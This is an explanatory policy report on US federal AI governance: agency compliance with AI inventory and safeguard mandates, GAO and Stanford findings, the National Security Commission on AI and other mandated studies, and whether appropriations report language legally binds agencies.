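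The agency might say that a claims examiner reads each of the software's recommendations but makes the decision. The software would probably still have needed the safeguards under the 2024 test, which covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Under the 2025 test, the agency can argue that the examiner's judgment is the principal basis for the decision and skip the safeguards. That argument is weak if examiners agree with the software 98 times out of 100, but the agency itself decides whether to accept it.

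In August 2026, for example, OPM advised agencies that AI used to support the evaluation of federal job applicants, or for quality control before a job offer, likely falls outside the stricter category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). That may be right for software that checks whether an application is complete, but it is more doubtful for software that scores applicants if a manager reads only the top ten.

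### What the 2022 Stanford study counted

DoD usually reports to Congress in private, but civilian agencies have to meet many of these duties in public, so outsiders can check at least part of their record. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked compliance with the AI in Government Act, the executive order on trustworthy AI, and a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider". In October and November 2022, they searched agency websites and other public sources for signs that anyone had carried out each one.

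| Source of the requirements | Confirmed as done | Could not tell | Not done by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 39% | 57% | 4% |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 58% | 16% |

(The paper's own table has the first and last headings the wrong way round, but its text gives the right order.)

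The government complied with the statute much less than with the orders, although the percentages imply that only six of the 45 requirements came from the statute. The researchers confirmed that GSA had set up its center, but found that the government had met none of the act's four requirements with deadlines. OMB and OPM were more responsible for this than the agencies that use AI. An agency's plan falls due only after OMB issues its memorandum, which it had not done by late 2022, so no agency's plan was overdue.

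The study does not show that agencies ignored three-quarters of their duties, because it put many of those duties in the "could not tell" column. Officials may carefully follow an order to "consider" AI when drawing up a budget and still leave no public trace. The researchers gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous, and they acknowledged that more work might be under way that was not public. Failing to find a document is much better evidence of noncompliance when the duty was to publish it, since a report that the public cannot find has not served its purpose even if it exists.

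The inventories were a duty of this kind. Lawrence and colleagues identified 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the trustworthy AI order might cover and found no inventory for 168 of them, or 76 percent. But some of the 168 probably had no AI, and the order did not say whether agencies without AI had to report that. The researchers therefore looked separately at 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using machine learning, and 23 of them, or 47 percent, had not published an inventory. The 47 percent figure is the better estimate of the share of agencies that were failing to comply.

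Published inventories had gaps too. Customs and Border Protection left out the face recognition system it uses to check travelers, even though it had a public website about the system. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three offices, but a fourth office had said two years earlier that it had more than 60 AI projects. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found some.

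Under the 2019 order, agencies that regulate industry had to publish plans for regulating AI. The study also found that only five of the 41 agencies the researchers checked had done so, and that even a published plan could have almost no content. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, identified 11 statutes that gave it some authority over AI and described four regulatory actions it planned to take.

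### What Congress's auditor found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can ask officials for records that university researchers cannot see. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reviewed 23 major agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, and the other three reported none. GAO found that only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information, and that the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data in their inventories. GAO's access to records therefore did not remove the concern that Lawrence and colleagues had raised a year earlier.

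GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier*, a note by the law firm GRSM. GAO also pointed out that agencies still had no government-wide guidance on how to acquire and use AI. OMB issued that guidance three months later in its 2024 memorandum. The problem of incomplete inventories has lasted longer.

GAO's next review, published in September 2024 under the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 13 management and hiring requirements from Biden's executive order. In sharp contrast to the earlier review, it found that the responsible offices had fully carried out all 13 by June 2024, about eight months after Biden signed the order.

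This doesn't prove that executive orders work better than statutes, because GAO chose the 13 requirements and most of them fell to a few central offices rather than dozens of agencies. But those offices included OMB and OPM, which had missed their deadlines under the AI in Government Act. The president they worked for issued the order and could expect results before the next election. The act became law 24 days before a change of administration, so it passed to officials who had not asked for it and had many other things to do.

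### Why agencies fell behind

Neither act provided funding. The AI in Government Act directed GSA to staff its new center mainly with people it already had or could borrow from other agencies. An agency that wanted a good inventory had to take staff off other work to find and describe every system in use. Lawrence and colleagues warned that agencies might see such duties as "unfunded mandates" and treat them as checklists.

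Few agencies had enough people who understood AI. The Stanford researchers cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 318 federal technical job postings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, up from 184 in 2021. From the start of 2025 to its publication in April 2026, it found only 160 postings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce then, and recently hired specialists were among the easiest to dismiss. Job postings are an imperfect measure of who works in government, but they suggest that agencies were taking on more AI with less new expertise.

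It was often unclear who had to act. The 2019 order did not name the agencies that needed a plan. When the Stanford researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies the order covered, they got no answer. The trustworthy AI order didn't explain whether a department should report for its sub-agencies. The broad section 238 definition of AI also caused trouble, because each agency had to decide for itself what to list.

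Agencies also faced no set penalty for failing to comply. Some commenters on the 2024 draft asked OMB to make its approval of agency budgets depend on compliance. OMB declined, saying it did not think it necessary or appropriate to commit to this in advance, particularly since the statutes and orders did not call for it. People affected by an agency's AI can do little to enforce compliance either, because the 2025 memorandum creates no rights for the public. A claimant who loses benefits may have other legal grounds to sue but cannot rely on the memorandum alone.

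Lawrence and colleagues mostly attribute noncompliance to weak capacity, made worse by vague instructions. Their evidence would also fit agencies that could have complied but did not consider it important. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 of the Commerce Department's 49 uses of AI. The researchers suggest it may have wanted to show why its AI work deserved more funding, which it later received. If so, an agency's interest in the result can affect compliance as much as its skill does.

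### What seems to have helped

Publicity may have caused the improvement. After the Stanford group released its first results in December 2022, eight agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Transportation and OPM, published an inventory or an explanation. But Congress wrote the inventory duty into statute that same month, so it is hard to know which prompted them, if either did. All but one of the agencies known to have published inventories after the study are subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gives OMB more authority over their finances. The researchers therefore think pressure from the White House may have played a part.

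Clearer responsibility probably also helped. The 2024 memorandum made each Chief AI Officer responsible for the agency's compliance plan, so OMB knew whom to contact. But OMB refused a request to make agencies name the official responsible for each element of the plan, arguing that a public list would soon be out of date. OMB also began to explain in more detail what belongs in an inventory.

By January 2025, enough agencies had produced the plans that were missing in 2022 for Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) to compare them item by item with OMB's template. FedScoop reported that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate, had commissioned the comparison. After OMB issued the 2025 memorandum, agencies had another 180 days to produce new plans.

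### The inventories in 2025

Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, about five times the 2023 total. Brookings compared the last two years in more detail.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reported | About 2,100 | More than 3,600 |
| Uses that agencies placed in the stricter category | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| Average number of uses per large agency | 114 | 211 |
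| Average number of uses per small agency | 4 | 5 |

Some of this growth is real, and some comes from better instructions on what to report. The totals also depend on who is counting. Brookings' figures imply about 720 uses in 2023, well below the 1,200 that GAO reported that year. For 2025, Brookings counted 41 agencies with uses to report and an increase of 69 percent over 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* counted 56 agencies and said the total had more than doubled. The two sources may have used different versions of the 2024 list, and some of the 56 agencies may have reported that they had no AI.

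Of the AI uses in the inventory with a reported status, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or at an earlier stage. More than half of the entries did not specify whether agency staff or a contractor had developed the system. Among those that did, contractors worked on 72 percent of the systems in full use. Contractors' involvement matters for safety because an agency may depend on them for information about how its own system works.

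OMB's instructions can also make widespread uses look rare. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows an agency to list certain common uses once even if many of its offices have them, including scheduling internal meetings and tracking working time. This sensibly avoids repetitive entries, but it means the total number of entries does not measure how much AI the government uses.

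Agencies have improved least at reporting safeguards. The rules require them to provide information about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation in 2025 lacked at least some of this information.

An agency that left a box empty might have tested the system thoroughly without recording it, or it might have had nothing to report. The 2025 memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met the minimum practices, so some may not have finished. But an agency that has already tested a system can record that in a few minutes, so unfinished paperwork probably doesn't explain most of the gaps. The 2026 inventories should be a better test because the deadline will have passed.

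### What an inventory can reveal about safety

Inventories are most useful for showing outsiders where to look. Someone denied a benefit can find out whether the agency has an AI system for handling claims. A reporter or a congressional aide can compare one year's list with the next and ask about changes.

Brookings did this for more than 1,000 uses that it could match between 2024 and 2025 by agency and name. Of those in the stricter categories in 2024, 175 were high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded systems helped FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses moved into the stricter category, including systems for health care billing and diagnosis.

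The downgrades may be correct, since an agent who gets a ranked list of threats can still read all of them. But if agents have time for only half the list, the ranking largely determines which threats they examine, whoever makes the formal decision. The inventory makes this question visible but omits the information needed to answer it, such as how often agents overrule the software and what happens to the threats at the bottom of the list.

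Inventories usually include little information about how well a system works. Suppose the disability software wrongly recommends denying 2 percent of valid claims, and another agency's software wrongly recommends denying 20 percent. Both agencies could truthfully report that they had tested their systems and assessed the impact. A reader would need the error rates, preferably for different groups of claimants, to see that one system was much more dangerous. Lawrence and colleagues noted that some agencies have gone beyond the minimum and published performance measures, but readers cannot count on finding them.

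The inventories omit many important systems. Statutory exemptions cover DoD and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's safety practices do not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, even at a civilian agency. Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The trustworthy AI order excluded AI embedded in common commercial products, which made sense for a spelling checker. But a general chatbot is also a common commercial product, and an official could use one to summarize the evidence in an asylum case.

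Year-to-year changes are hard to follow because some entries have no permanent identification number. When an entry disappears, the agency may have shut the system down, merged it with another or renamed it, so readers may be unable to tell whether a system that failed a safety test is still in use.

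## Do commissions and mandated studies change policy?

Congress can learn what agencies are doing from AI inventories, and it can mandate studies of what the government should do, but nobody has to follow the recommendations. Results have varied widely. Congress enacted some of a national security commission's proposals before the commission had finished its final report, but outsiders can't easily find out whether the intelligence agencies ever delivered a report on deepfakes that was due in June 2020.

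### The National Security Commission on AI

Section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body to advise Congress and the president. Its work covered ethics, international law and data sharing as well as the technology, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). Senior members of six congressional committees, including both armed services committees, chose 12 of them. The commission therefore had ready access to lawmakers who could turn its ideas into law.

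The commission made proposals throughout 2020, before its final report. At one meeting that year, it unanimously approved 35 recommendations, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. It also drafted bill text for many of its proposals. This saves a committee's staff a good deal of work, because they can edit a draft instead of writing one from a general goal.

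The commission delivered its final report in March 2021 but stayed open until October, which gave it time to work on carrying out its own recommendations. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said it would spend six months working on the main ones with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* reported that the commissioners would concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA.

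### How many recommendations became law?

*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, which summarizes an article in Wired, reports that over 190 laws in 2021 alone contained the commission's recommendations. This cannot be literally true, because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year. Even the Emerging Technology Observatory's section-by-section count came to only 147 in a little over five years. The figure may refer to individual recommendations, or to provisions that partly reflect them.

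The commission's adopted recommendations are difficult to count reliably. Anyone counting would have to decide whether to include those that Congress weakened, and how much credit the commission deserves for ideas that others were also promoting. Two of its proposals from March 2020 illustrate these problems.

One of the commission's recommendations was a steering committee on emerging technology, led by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 236 of the FY2021 NDAA, enacted nine months later, permits the Secretary of Defense to set up such a committee but does not require it. A simple tally would still count the recommendation as a success. Stanford HAI's summary of the section lists the deputy secretary, the vice chairman and several under secretaries of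 defense as members, but nobody from outside DoD. The committee was to write a technology strategy, recommend changes to defense planning and end by October 2024. In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress required DoD to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the same deputy secretary and vice chairman positions.

The commission also proposed a task force and a pilot program for the National AI Research Resource, which a later bill, the CREATE AI Act, would have made permanent. Section 5106 of the FY2021 NDAA created the task force but not the pilot. The commission does not deserve all the credit for this section, because Stanford HAI had also campaigned for a research resource and says it played a leading role in shaping the legislation.

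Congress followed up on the commission's final report in Section 247 of the FY2022 NDAA, which requires reports and briefings on the recommendations about DoD. These must cover the activities undertaken to pursue the recommendations and the funding for each, according to AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. This information is more useful to Congress than a count of laws because the committees can question DoD if it accepts a recommendation but spends nothing on it.

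### Industry ties and closed meetings

Amazon, Google and Oracle all sell computing services to the government, so executives from these companies were giving advice that could affect their employers' sales. Congress wanted people who understood large AI systems, and many of them worked in industry. The conflict of interest did not necessarily make the executives' advice bad, but it made it more important for outsiders to see how the commission reached its conclusions, and at first they could see very little.

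The commission closed all its full and working group meetings to the public in its first year, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. A commentator quoted in Lawfare complained that the public knew only that the members had met, not what they had recommended. EPIC asked for the commission's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued in 2019 when it got no answer.

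The commission argued that the act did not apply to it. According to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019), Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December 2019 and likened the government's request that he not read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child." The commission began releasing past records in January 2020.

Access to past records would not let the public into future meetings, so EPIC also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on June 1 that one body could be subject to both laws. The commission had to meet in public because its members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must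 Meet in Open* (2020).

The commission scheduled its first public plenary meeting for July 20, 2020, EPIC (2020) reported. The House passed its version of the FY2021 NDAA the next day. The public could therefore attend later meetings but had missed those in which the commission shaped its first proposals for that bill. The two sides settled the case in July 2021, four months after the final report, according to EPIC (2021). Congress could prevent a similar dispute by stating in each mandate whether the body must meet in public.

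### The National AI Research Resource

Section 5106 required the research resource task force to decide whether the resource was feasible and to work out who should own it, how to govern it, what computing and data it needed, and how to protect privacy and civil rights. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office led the group, and the law divided its 12 seats equally among federal agencies, universities and private organizations.

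The task force published its plan in January 2023 and estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. Only Congress could provide money on that scale, and the CREATE AI Act stalled. Without a new statute, President Biden directed NSF in his executive order on AI to start a pilot of the plan. The pilot began in January 2024 and gave researchers access to resources from companies such as NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

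The pilot continued after President Trump revoked that order, and his administration's AI Action Plan supported the resource in July 2025. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run an operations center, which it called a first step from the pilot toward a lasting national program. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF said the pilot had by then supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners.

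The award is worth $35 million over five years, Bruch (2026) reports. It pays for operations, management and coordination but not for research or for buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The center can help a biologist who needs a thousand chips apply for them, find a partner with spare capacity and offer training, but if no partner has the chips, it cannot use this award to buy them. The $35 million is not directly comparable with the task force's $2.6 billion, which covered far more than operations, but the government has clearly committed to something much smaller than the task force's plan.

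The research resource still has no permanent status in law, as MeriTalk pointed out in September 2026, although GovExec describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier that year to give it that status. Legal status matters because NSF can change its priorities quickly. Starting in April 2025, it terminated many grants that the administration considered too focused on diversity, including some on AI and deepfake detection. A statute would make the resource harder to close, although Congress would still have to fund it.

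### The deepfake reports

Congress asked for two sets of reports on deepfakes, one from the intelligence agencies and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The FY2020 NDAA contained the first request, along with a prize competition for detecting deepfakes, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019). Section 5709 gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to report on how foreign governments were using or could use deepfakes. The report had to assess China's and Russia's capabilities and explain how quickly and accurately US agencies could recognize a fake. It also had to identify which intelligence offices led, or should lead, the response.

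The report was due on June 17, 2020. Congress also required annual updates on any significant changes but repealed that requirement in December 2022, according to the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*. The director must still notify the intelligence committees of credible information that a foreign government is trying to use deepfakes against US elections. These notifications may be more useful to the committees than annual updates, since they concern actual attempts.

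The law required an unclassified report, with an optional classified annex, but did not require anyone to publish it. When Rob Miller requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, the director's office was supposed to answer by January 9, 2023. It told him that about 575 requests were ahead of his and later estimated that his would take 120 to 180 days. The committees may have received the report on time and used it in private, and Miller's request shows only that this is hard for the public to check.

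The Homeland Security mandate began as the Deepfake Report Act, which Senators Rob Portman and Brian Schatz offered as an amendment to the FY2021 NDAA, according to MeriTalk. The Senate had already passed it as a standalone bill, and its text, as published by the U.S. Congress, closely resembles section 9004 of the NDAA. Section 9004 requires the department to report within a year of enactment and "annually thereafter for 5 years" (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004*, 2021). The first report was due by January 1, 2022, and the last, on a literal reading, is due on January 1, 2027.

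*DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries* (Edwards, 2025) describes a 99-page report that the department released in January 2025 on how adversaries could use generative AI. The report was probably part of this series, because it covers much the same ground and came from the office that section 9004 makes responsible. If it was the report due that January 1, it was only nine days late.

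One of the report's case studies was a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down stock prices in May 2023. The report also warned that federal agencies still needed to "define respective roles" for responding to a foreign deepfake attack in progress. More than five years earlier, Congress had asked the intelligence agencies a similar question about who should take the lead. The report came out in the last days of the Biden administration, so new officials had to decide what to do about the warning. It got "scant media attention", according to Law Street Media's *Questioning U.S. Readiness for Deepfake Attacks*.

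In December 2020, a contributor to The Hill suggested that these mandates could prepare the way for federal regulation of deepfakes. A bill introduced the next year instead proposed another study, which would have created a task force to investigate standards for showing where digital content came from. Congress later regulated some deepfakes in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that law deals with intimate images rather than foreign disinformation, the subject of the intelligence mandate.

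### The study of AI and work

Section 5105 of the FY2021 NDAA directed NSF to hire the National Academies, a nonprofit that advises the government on science, to study how AI was affecting workers across the economy. Congress wanted the results within two years, by January 1, 2023. The National Academy of Sciences dates the study's release to November 21, 2024, almost 23 months after the deadline.

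The delay probably made the study better. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a committee that met the deadline would have had about a month to consider it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) discusses ChatGPT and similar systems at length. The National Academies also admit that their previous report on the subject, from 2017, failed to anticipate how AI would develop, including how soon people would adopt language models.

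The committee could not tell Congress how many jobs AI would create or destroy, but it described three possible futures. AI might replace mid-level workers while increasing demand for elite experts. It might make more kinds of workers valuable by helping them do work that would otherwise take more training. Or it might outperform people at nearly everything, which the committee thought unlikely in the near future, partly because of AI's limitations at the time. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so Congress should not rely on that judgment.

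The study's more durable advice was to measure AI's effects on work better and share the results in close to real time. Some members of Congress have since proposed this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has sections on adding AI questions to federal surveys and on detailed forecasts for the occupations AI is most likely to affect. The overlap suggests the study may have had some influence, but the need for better data is obvious enough that the drafters could have arrived at the idea without the study.

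Other members have asked for a new study. In December 2025, three Senate Democrats introduced the Workforce of the Future Act, which would have several cabinet secretaries examine AI's effects on workers, according to FedScoop. The bill's text calls for an interim report within six months of enactment, a final report within a year and another report three years later. If the bill had passed immediately, the final report would have been due about two years after the Academies' study.

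### Are studies a way to postpone decisions?

A study lets members of Congress show concern about a problem without deciding what to do about it. The Workforce of the Future Act can be criticized for this because its sponsors already had a long, recent study of the same subject. They could reply that a one-time study of AI goes out of date quickly and that their bill would provide regular updates. They were also in the minority party, so a study may have been the most they could hope to pass.

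Section 232 of the FY2022 NDAA is a clearer example of a study that delayed action. Its title refers to a pilot program to create data collections for developing military AI, but according to Stanford HAI, the section only authorized the defense secretary to evaluate the idea. DoD then had 270 days to recommend whether to proceed with a pilot. There may have been good reasons for caution about sharing military data, but Congress could have ordered a small pilot and learned from the results.

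The task force's two years of planning for the research resource were useful, because Congress could hardly have written a sensible law in 2020 for an institution that nobody had designed. But Congress has had the plan since January 2023, so the need for study can't explain the delay since then. Disagreement about priorities, lack of floor time and the cost are better explanations.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is the strongest evidence that commissions can change policy. Congress acted on several of its proposals while the commission was still working, and it kept giving lawmakers new ones.

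| Mandate | What it produced | Who could use it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Specific proposals, many with bill text | The armed services committees, in the next NDAA | Several provisions, some weaker than the commission wanted |
| Research resource task force | A plan for one institution | NSF for a pilot; Congress for the full version | A small working program without permanent legal status |
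| Deepfake reports | Assessments of a threat | Many agencies, with unclear roles | No known major change in policy |
| National Academies study | Findings and a list of data needs | Agencies, states, schools and employers | Proposals for better data and another study |

Draft text and timing helped the commission most. The armed services committees write a bill every year, so a proposal that missed one NDAA could go into the next. The Academies had no such annual bill, so even an excellent recommendation about retraining workers would have needed a willing committee and, very likely, years of work on a separate bill.

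Sponsors also matter after a study is finished, because they are among the members with the most reason to use it. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, two years before Homeland Security published its 99-page report. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson, whose AI initiative became the part of the NDAA that ordered the workforce study, left Congress the same month. Schatz and Frank Lucas, Johnson's cosponsor, were still in Congress, but both reports were late, and each came out after one of its sponsors had left.

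The commission proposed measures that the defense committees could easily adopt, while the Academies had to answer a much broader question about the whole economy, so the commission's advantages do not show that its advice was better. A commission that concentrates on what can go into the next bill may also neglect recommendations that would take longer or offend the committees it depends on. The research resource suggests another route for those recommendations, in which an agency uses its existing legal power to try part of a plan before Congress agrees on the rest.

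## Does report language bind an agency?

Report language does not legally bind an agency unless a statute makes it binding. It sounds firmer than a commission's advice because a committee "directs" an agency to act and usually sets a date. Agencies mostly follow it even when it isn't binding, since they will need something from the same committee the next year. NIST's model-testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has depended on this arrangement since it was founded as the US AI Safety Institute.

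### A fighter plane and a children's program

In 1974 Congress gave the Navy money toward a new fighter. The negotiators' statement made use of the money conditional on adapting the plane the Air Force chose, but the act itself did not. The Air Force chose the F-16, but the Navy picked a different design, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had offered a carrier version of the F-16, protested to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO.

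The Comptroller General rejected the protest in the 1975 *LTV Aerospace* decision, reasoning that when Congress appropriates a lump sum without restricting its use in the act, it does not intend to bind the agency legally, whatever the committees wrote about how they expected the agency to spend the money. The Navy had not broken the law, though it had a practical duty to respect the committees' expectations and risked strained relations with Congress if it did not.

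The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service receives a lump sum from Congress each year. From 1978 it spent some of this money on a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. The program's 11 to 16 staff visited communities monthly. No statute mentioned the program. Congress knew about it because the Service kept reporting on it, and in 1982 the House Appropriations Committee wrote that it was "pleased to hear" of the program's success. In 1985 the Service stopped treating the children directly and reassigned the staff to a nationwide effort. Some of the 426 children then in the program sued.

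Two lower courts sided with the children, and the appeals court relied partly on the repeated references to the program in legislative history. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that committee reports on how an agency should spend a lump sum create no legal requirements, and that courts may not review how the agency divides the money as long as the spending serves purposes the statutes allow. Congress could have protected the program by writing it into law. The Court pointed out that Congress had put other limits on the same agency's money, including one on leasing buildings.

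The legal scholar Lawrence disputes the part of the ruling about judicial review. Lawrence finds that there was no tradition of leaving such spending decisions to agencies, although the Court relied on one. The government's lawyer first explicitly argued that there was such a tradition in rebuttal at the oral hearing. If Lawrence is right, the children should at least have had a chance to argue that the Service acted unreasonably. The committee's praise might have helped them as evidence, but it would not have been law.

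The rule can also work against an agency. In a 2012 case, the government used legislative history to argue that Congress had approved paying tribal contractors only a share of what they claimed. The Court rejected the argument, citing the same passage from *Lincoln v. Vigil*.

Report language does not by itself bind an agency, a rule that Stiff (2021), in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, traces to the Constitution. A bill becomes law only after both chambers pass the same text and present it to the president, and neither chamber votes on the report. In one of Stiff's examples, Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The explanatory statement told the FBI to report the results to the appropriations committees and to consider new evidence about the attacks. Campaigners sued over evidence they thought the FBI had ignored, and a court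 dismissed the case. The act paid for a review but did not require a report, and the statement could not add that duty.

Courts have treated defense authorizations the same way. The statement accompanying the FY2015 NDAA took the position that a law giving blind vendors priority for certain contracts did not cover some jobs in military dining halls. Several district courts refused to treat that position as law. An AI direction found only in an NDAA's joint explanatory statement would face the same problem in court.

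### How a statute can make a report binding

Congress can give a report legal force through incorporation by reference, which means writing a statute that treats an outside document as part of its text. GAO's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2008* (2008) examined seven provisions that did this. One gave the Institute of Museum and Library Services about $268 million and set aside $18,610,000 of it for projects "in the amounts specified in the explanatory statement". A table in the statement listed an amount for each project, and the amounts totaled $18,610,000. The institute therefore could not move money from a listed museum to one it preferred.

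GAO applied two tests. The statute must show a clear intention to incorporate the outside text, and readers must be able to tell exactly which text it refers to and what that text requires. Some of the seven provisions set spending at 98 percent of the amounts in the statement, which was definite enough because anyone could do the calculation. A statute telling an agency to "consider the concerns in the committee report" would probably fail both tests.

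Incorporating documents by reference is much older than Congress. English judges accepted in 1607 that a will could give effect to another document that nobody had formally executed. Courts have given only limited support to the technique's use in spending laws, and Stiff found no case that directly tested a spending table in a report. In the closest case, the chocolate maker Hershey challenged a law that enacted milk-pricing rules by citing another bill. Hershey argued that Congress had to vote on the entire text and present all of it to the president. A district court disagreed, partly because the president could have read the cited documents before signing. The appeals court upheld the result for a different reason.

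However, GAO and the Justice Department both accept the method, so an agency that ignored an incorporated table would have little official support. A president would also find it hard to excuse the agency. In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies not to base spending on earmarks, or funds for particular projects, that appeared only in committee reports and similar documents. But the order exempted spending required by law, and GAO concluded that this exemption would cover the incorporated tables.

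Defense spending laws can also make parts of an explanatory statement binding. The fiscal 2020 act required DoD to follow certain tables in the statement "to the same extent as if the tables were included in the text". This requirement covered programs that Congress had funded above the president's request. If Congress adds $20 million for an AI testing program in such a table, DoD must spend the money on that program. DoD has much more freedom if a committee only writes that it "supports" the program.

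### What a "same effect" clause changes

Many spending laws contain a clause that seems to incorporate an explanatory statement into the law but has much less effect. For example, section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives proposal of December 8, 2026, which was not yet law, would give an explanatory statement "the same effect" on how funds are allocated and the law is carried out as a conference committee's joint explanatory statement. Conference committee statements do not bind agencies, so the clause would create no new duties.

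Congress began using this clause in the fiscal 2008 spending law, which the House and Senate finished by trading amendments. That process has no conference committee to write an official joint statement, so the clause identifies a substitute statement, usually one that an appropriations chair has placed in the *Congressional Record*.

The substitute matters when the statute is ambiguous. Courts often treat a conference statement as the best evidence of what Congress meant, other than the statute itself, because negotiators from both chambers agreed to it. Without the clause, a judge might give the document no more weight than a speech by one of the bill's sponsors. One appeals court gave roughly that weight to a joint statement on the 1978 bankruptcy law.

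Suppose a law provides money for "evaluating AI systems", and NIST wants to know whether the phrase covers Chinese models. The explanatory statement includes them, but an earlier House report leaves them out. The clause gives a court, or NIST's lawyers, a good reason to follow the explanatory statement. If the statement also directs NIST to publish its results every month, but the law does not mention publication, the clause does not create that duty. The law in the FBI case had a similar clause, and it did not help the people who sued.

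Explanatory statements also pass on instructions from earlier reports. In the Congressional Record (2026), the fiscal 2026 statement for financial services and general government gives the House committee's report language "the same weight" as its own, unless otherwise noted. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C—Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* states that agencies "shall" comply with both committees' earlier language unless the new statement contradicts it. These sentences help an agency work out which of several documents to follow, but they cannot give the earlier reports legal force because they are not in the statute.

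| Wording | Where it appears | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee directs the Secretary to provide a briefing" | Committee report | None by itself |
| Earlier report language "carries the same weight" | Explanatory statement | Shows which earlier directions still stand, but does not make them law |
| The statement has "the same effect" as a conference statement | Statute | Makes the statement the leading guide to ambiguous text |
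| Money is available "in the amounts specified in the explanatory statement" | Statute | Makes those amounts binding |

### Why agencies usually comply

In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, the Supreme Court warned that an agency that disregards Congress's expectations may face "grave political consequences" (reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). An agency head who skips a committee briefing may soon have to ask the same committee for money or new powers. The committee can cut the request, hold a hearing, turn the direction into law or withhold some of the agency's money until it complies.

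Some laws also give reports a practical role. Appropriations acts often require agencies to notify the committees before moving money between programs, and the reports help establish how much each program was supposed to get. NIST might be legally free to shift money away from AI testing but still have to tell the committees first, giving them time to object. McNellis (2021), in *Appropriations Report Language*, similarly writes that reports do not bind agencies as statutes do but affect how they commit their funds.

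Most directions also take little effort to follow. If a committee wants a one-hour briefing on an existing program, refusing would probably cause more trouble than preparing some slides. Officials sometimes want the direction because it helps them win staff or attention for their work. Agencies are less likely to comply when a direction would take a lot of money or work, or when it conflicts with what the White House or the agency's head wants.

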